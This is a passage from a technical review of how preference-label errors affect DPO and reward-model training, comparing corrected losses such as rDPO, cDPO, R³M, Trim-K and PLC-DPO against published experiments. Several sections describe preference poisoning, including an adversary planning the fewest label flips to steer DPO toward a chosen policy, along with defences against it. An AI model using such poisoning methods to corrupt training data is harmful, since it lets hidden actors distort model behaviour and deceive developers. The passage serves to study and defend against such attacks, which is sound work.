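Substituting this into the loss gives each label its ordinary DPO gradient weight, σ(−m), capped at λ. At λ = 0.5, a label that contradicts the policy by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.95. The cap also exaggerates clean preferences somewhat. On a pair with many clean labels and p = 0.9, the margin settles at 2.83 instead of 2.20.

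The theorem of Bukharin and colleagues says that the mean squared error in the rewards is at most of order

(s + k)/(γ²n),

where k is the number of separate rewards to estimate, one for each combination of prompt and answer. If s is no larger than k, the corruption doesn't change the order of the error. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, that allows about 4,000 corrupted labels. But if the adversary controls a fixed fraction of the data, then s = αn, and taking the square root gives an error of order √α that never disappears. This is the same dependence that Zhou and colleagues find for the stronger adversary.

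R³M becomes plain maximum likelihood at the penalty the theorem uses. The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n labels but adds up the penalties, so each label's loss is weighed against a penalty of 1 per unit of δ. Increasing δ by one unit always lowers the logistic loss by less than 1, so the best choice is δ = 0 for every label. The theorem is therefore a guarantee for the uncorrected method. It doesn't show that R³M is better than ordinary training, or support the paper's claim that R³M provably identifies the corrupted labels.

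### Experiments with chosen flips

Bukharin and colleagues tested the effect of flipping the clearest comparisons. They trained simulated robots from preferences based on a programmed reward, and in each batch they reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward gaps. The table gives the average return over ten runs, as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The paper reports that 6.25% of labels were flipped for the first column, and the shares for the last two columns are calculated from that figure and the paper's formula.

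| Robot and method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, standard loss | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah, R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant, R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Both methods work at the smallest share of flipped labels and fail at the largest. If 25% of labels were flipped at random, the better behaviour would still be ahead in every comparison on average, but these flips consistently put the worst behaviours ahead of the best. R³M helps somewhat, though the differences are often small compared with the variation between runs. These flips were not the worst case, because the experimenters chose them by reward gap without targeting a particular behaviour.

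R³M also had higher win rates than DPO on two language datasets without added flips, with 64.1% against 59.9% in dialogue and 62.1% against 57.7% in summarization. It assigned a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summarization data are noisier, but the shares also depend on λ, which sets how surprising a label must be before it gets a shift.

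*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies targeted attacks, in which an adversary seeks the smallest set of flips that makes DPO produce a policy close to one the adversary has chosen. For log-linear policies, the adversary can plan the flips before training begins, because each flip changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same fact for defence. A flip's impact is β times the length of the pair's feature difference, so the defender can compute it without knowing which label is correct. If the adversary can flip at most K labels, the Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest impact, whether or not their labels were flipped. A softer version gives these pairs less weight instead.

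Yang and colleagues prove that Trim-K keeps the gradient within a distance of order K/N of the gradient on N clean labels. But plain DPO has a similar guarantee, since K flips can move its gradient by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by N. The explicit bound for Trim-K contains the same sum, because removing pairs also changes the gradient, plus further terms that include the effect of the remaining flips. Trim-K's worst-case bound is therefore looser than plain DPO's. Yang and colleagues note that their bounds don't rank the methods.

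Trim-K can still help in practice if the pairs it removes resemble the rest of the data. In tests on Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, it helped most when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs. The softer version kept more clean information but was somewhat less robust. Neither version is designed to protect a rare subject like drug interactions. Impact depends on how much a pair's two answers differ, regardless of how few comparisons cover the subject, and answers about a rare subject may differ by an ordinary amount.

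## Do the corrected losses help when language models are trained?

Published results are mixed. Robust DPO (rDPO) did much better than plain DPO in its original test, where the experimenters deliberately flipped 40% of the labels. On preference data without added flips, some groups have found it better than DPO, others about equal, and others clearly worse. Conservative DPO (cDPO) usually does worse than plain DPO. In recent comparisons, the larger gains come from methods that assess each label individually or remove suspect pairs.

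### Film reviews with 40% of labels reversed

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. The task was to continue a review in a positive tone from its first 20 tokens. They used gpt2-large, a small language model already fine-tuned on such reviews. Each opening had four continuations, which made six pairs, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, labelled the higher-scoring review as better, then reversed each label with probability 0.4. They trained the model for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over 10,000 pairs.

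| Loss | Mean reward, 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

rDPO on flipped labels matches DPO on clean ones. The order of rDPO, DPO and cDPO also agrees with the theory. Before the flips the better review always won, so p = 1, and at ε = 0.4 the three losses aim for preference probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.52.

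This was an easy test for rDPO. The experimenters knew the flip rate and had removed the close pairs. The clean labels had no Bradley-Terry randomness, so the correct margin was infinite and rDPO's unbounded loss could do no harm. The score also measures only reward, not how far the policy has moved from the reference, so it favours whichever loss moves the policy most. DPO with a smaller β might have done as well on the same labels.

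The gaps between scores are hard to judge because the published standard deviations measure variation across reviews, not across training runs. DPO's final score is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what you would get if 88% of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. DPO's score fell to 0.72 at step 400 and later recovered, which suggests that training itself varied a good deal.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models with the three losses and then ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Mean reward was 0.94 with the unbiased loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with the uncorrected loss, compared with 0.99 without flips. Smoothing beat the uncorrected loss, the reverse of the DPO result. Smoothing may have kept the reward model from memorizing flipped labels, but the results vary so much that the difference could also be due to chance.

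### How much damage is there to repair?

A correction can recover at most the performance lost to flipped labels, and at low flip rates that loss is small. Gao and colleagues measured the loss by training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to provide the clean labels and to measure how often the trained model beat its starting point. Below a 30% flip rate, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a 45% flip rate and made it worse only at 50%.

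This shape makes sense if the signal in the labels is proportional to 1 − 2ε. Going from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, 30% to 40% removes half, and 40% to 50% removes all of it. A corrected loss can therefore improve results far more in a test at 40% than it probably could on ordinary data.

Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularization by raising β or the dropout rate. Neither helped in general, and some settings made results worse. This is expected for β, because restoring the shrunken margins requires a smaller β.

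Dropping pairs with small reward gaps didn't help against random flips either. These flips are equally likely at any gap size, so the share of wrong labels stays the same. When errors were more common at smaller gaps, dropping pairs helped consistently at one threshold, even though this removed over half of the pairs. The filter used the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Three results on Anthropic's data

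Three groups have compared rDPO with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without flipping any additional labels, using models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their results differed on which method did better.

Chowdhury and colleagues used their tuned flip rate of 10%. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The table gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

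| Loss | gpt2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

rDPO leads in both columns, but the sample was probably small. To the published two decimals, all three Llama-2 figures are multiples of 1/166, and on that scale rDPO's lead over DPO is nine answers. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and found almost no difference between rDPO and DPO. The rDPO model won 52.0% of comparisons with the DPO model, averaged over several sets of prompts. They report that every method eventually got worse on this dataset because its answers come from old models and are poorer than what the starting model writes. When both answers are worse than the model's own, correcting the label may matter less than stopping training early.

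Yeh and Li (2025) found in *Clean First, Align Later* that rDPO did clearly worse than DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B with each method and scored its answers with a separate reward model. DPO's answers averaged 6.00 and rDPO's averaged 4.24, the lowest of the eight training methods they tried on this dataset. Their table of training settings lists no flip rate for rDPO. They presumably used a rate above zero, since a rate of zero would have made rDPO identical to DPO. A rate far above the true one could explain rDPO's low score.

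### Smoothing

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, report a negative result for cDPO. They took a dataset with preferences from both people and GPT-4-Turbo, reversed some of the labels, and fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on it. They then scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for which GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. The table gives the scores for GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. The starting model scored 6.75.

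| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.73 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.31 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.37 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 5.46 |

cDPO is behind at every flip rate, and the same holds for the human preferences. Tuning β at a 5% flip rate improved both methods but left DPO ahead. But DPO's own scores show that this test can't measure robustness to flips. With 75% of labels reversed, DPO trains mostly towards the worse answers, and it still scores as well as with none reversed. Whatever MT-Bench rewards here, it isn't what the labels contain. The results do show that smoothing can hurt a model that the flips themselves left unharmed.

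The better evidence for smoothing comes from reward models, where experimenters applied it selectively. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data in different random orders and averaged their margins for each pair. For about 25% of pairs, the average contradicted the recorded label, even though the models had trained on that label. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins.

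They then sorted the data by average margin, split it into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths scored below chance, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful. Smoothing helped with the most suspect labels. More surprisingly, it also helped with the highest-margin pairs, where the ordinary training loss fell to zero almost immediately and the model learned superficial patterns. It made little difference on pairs with almost no margin.

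Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues as using the cDPO loss to outperform ordinary training. Wang and colleagues used the same formula, but in their main comparison they smoothed only labels with a negative average margin and added a margin term for every pair. Selecting labels this way is a form of label detection, so the comparison lends little support to smoothing all labels equally. They also tried standard noise-correction methods and judged them unsuitable for preferences, because these methods usually assume the same error rate for every example.

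The ranking of the corrected and uncorrected reward models depended on the validation labels. On the original labels, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected ones, peaking at around 4,500 steps. On labels from GPT-4, and on pairs where both sets of labels agreed, the corrected models were more accurate overall and their accuracy fluctuated less. A developer with only the original validation set would have rejected the correction. When GPT-4 judged policies trained with these reward models, the correction clearly improved answers to harmful prompts but improved helpfulness less.

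### Sorting labels during training

PLC-DPO, the method Cho and colleagues propose, estimates during training how reliable each label is. It standardizes the pair's current margin using a running mean and standard deviation. The result sets the weights on three losses: the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a tie loss that pulls the margin towards zero. At the default settings, a one-standard-deviation change in the margin changes the odds that the label is clean rather than flipped by a factor of about 38. The first 7% of training steps use plain DPO, while the margins still carry little information.

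In their largest comparison, they trained models on four datasets without added flips and counted wins against DPO. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, and rDPO came second with 55.5%. But rDPO's average depends on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with stronger preferred answers, where it won 78.9%. It averaged about 47% on the other three datasets. HH-Golden's labels are nearly always right, so a gain there can't come from correcting flips. It more likely comes from a stronger push towards the labelled answer.

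They also added random label flips to two datasets and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The table gives each method's win rate against uncorrected DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so a score above 50% means the method helped.

| Dataset and added flips | rDPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, none | 48.3% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Nectar, 20% | 44.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar, 30% | 48.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
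| ORPO-mix, none | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 40.2% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 41.5% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

rDPO's theory covers random flips, yet rDPO does worse than DPO in all four rows with flips. The method tested may not have been rDPO, though. Cho and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues when they discuss earlier work, but for the baseline they cite a 2024 paper by Ryan Park and others on separating answer length from quality. If they ran that paper's method, the table doesn't test the unbiased loss. In earlier tests with 40% random flips, rDPO beat DPO by 11 points on Liang and colleagues' Reddit summaries and made no difference in Nishimori and colleagues' comparison.

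PLC-DPO finds flipped labels only moderately well. With 20% of labels flipped at random, its AUROC was 0.731. This is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than an unflipped one, and guessing would give 0.5. The average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped labels and 0.197 on unflipped ones. Because there were four times as many unflipped labels, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of them may have been wrong in the original data. On unaltered pairs, the flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779.

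The method did much worse when the experimenters flipped what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.293 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.368 at 10%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. At the two lowest rates, flipped labels tended to look less suspicious than unflipped ones. Cho and colleagues point out that the total flip weight rose with the flip rate, from 0.265 to 0.470, but a method that reverses individual labels has to identify which ones were flipped.

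PLC-DPO's high win rates probably don't come from label correction alone. It had a 60.7% win rate on UltraFeedback with no added flips. In an ablation on the same data with a smaller model, removing the reversed loss cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%. Applying a reversed loss to pairs with below-average margins also keeps margins from growing, which may help whether or not the labels are wrong.

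### Removing suspect pairs

Yeh and Li tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training. The most reliable was a vote among six public reward models. If more than half of them disagreed with a label, the pair was suspect, and a developer could remove it or reverse its label. The table gives the average score that a seventh reward model assigned to the trained model's answers.

| Training | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
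|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, suspect labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| DPO, suspect pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, suspect pairs removed | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Removing the suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets. If the labels had simply been flipped, reversing them should have worked at least as well, because it keeps the data. Yeh and Li looked at 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. The model can't learn much from either answer to such a prompt, and reversing the label doesn't fix that. Some suspect labels were also correct.

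rDPO with cleaning still scored lower than DPO without it on every dataset. Cleaning also helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where DPO gained nearly twice as much. If rDPO had already undone most of the harm from bad labels, cleaning should have added little. The likely reason is that much of what the vote removes isn't flips at all, so a loss that corrects for flips leaves it in place.

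These scores may overstate the benefit of cleaning. Six reward models choose the data and a seventh scores the result, and reward models tend to score responses similarly. The policy may therefore be learning to produce what reward models score highly rather than what people prefer. GPT-4o's judgments also favour the model trained on cleaned data, which wins or ties 65% to 77% of the time. But these figures include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50%, and each figure comes from only 200 prompts.

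### Why the results differ

At the start of training, all margins are zero and the gradients of the three losses point in exactly the same direction. They differ only in size, because every label has a weight of 0.5 under DPO, 0.5 × (1 − 2ε) under cDPO and 0.5/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO. Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which largely cancels this difference by rescaling gradients by their recent size. The gradient directions differ only as margins grow. At ε = 0.1, when a correct label's margin reaches 1, its weight has fallen to 54% of its starting value under DPO, 42% under cDPO and 63% under rDPO.

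How far margins grow depends on β and on the number of passes. Cho and colleagues trained for one pass with β = 0.01, where a margin of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 100 between the two answers. Training probably ends well before margins reach the targets that distinguish the losses. Devanathan and colleagues used β = 0.1, and DPO's training loss on unaltered human labels fell to 0.031, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.5. That model had largely memorized its labels. The first setting mostly tests how fast each loss increases the margin, and the second tests how each loss behaves when the model can memorize the labels, so there is no reason to expect the same loss to do best in both.

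Results can also vary as much between training runs of one method as they do between methods. Cho and colleagues retrained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared each model with a fixed DPO model. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, the retrained models had an average win rate of 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. On AlpacaEval 2 and UltraFeedback, which have more prompts, the standard deviation was about three points. rDPO's lead or deficit is often smaller than that.

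Model size made little difference between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In Cho and colleagues' main results on UltraFeedback without added flips, cDPO's average win rate against DPO was 46% for the models with 1.5, 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. rDPO's was 51%, 47% and 48%, respectively. This may change with much larger models, which memorize more easily.

The choice of measure matters too. rDPO corrects the size of the margins, but accuracy doesn't depend on that size. Style and length also affect judged win rates.

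"rDPO" may not refer to the same loss in every experiment. It is unclear which loss Cho and colleagues used for their baseline, and two published formulas for rDPO have the wrong sign. Hugging Face's TRL library sets the flip rate to zero by default, so a user who selects rDPO and changes nothing else trains with plain DPO.
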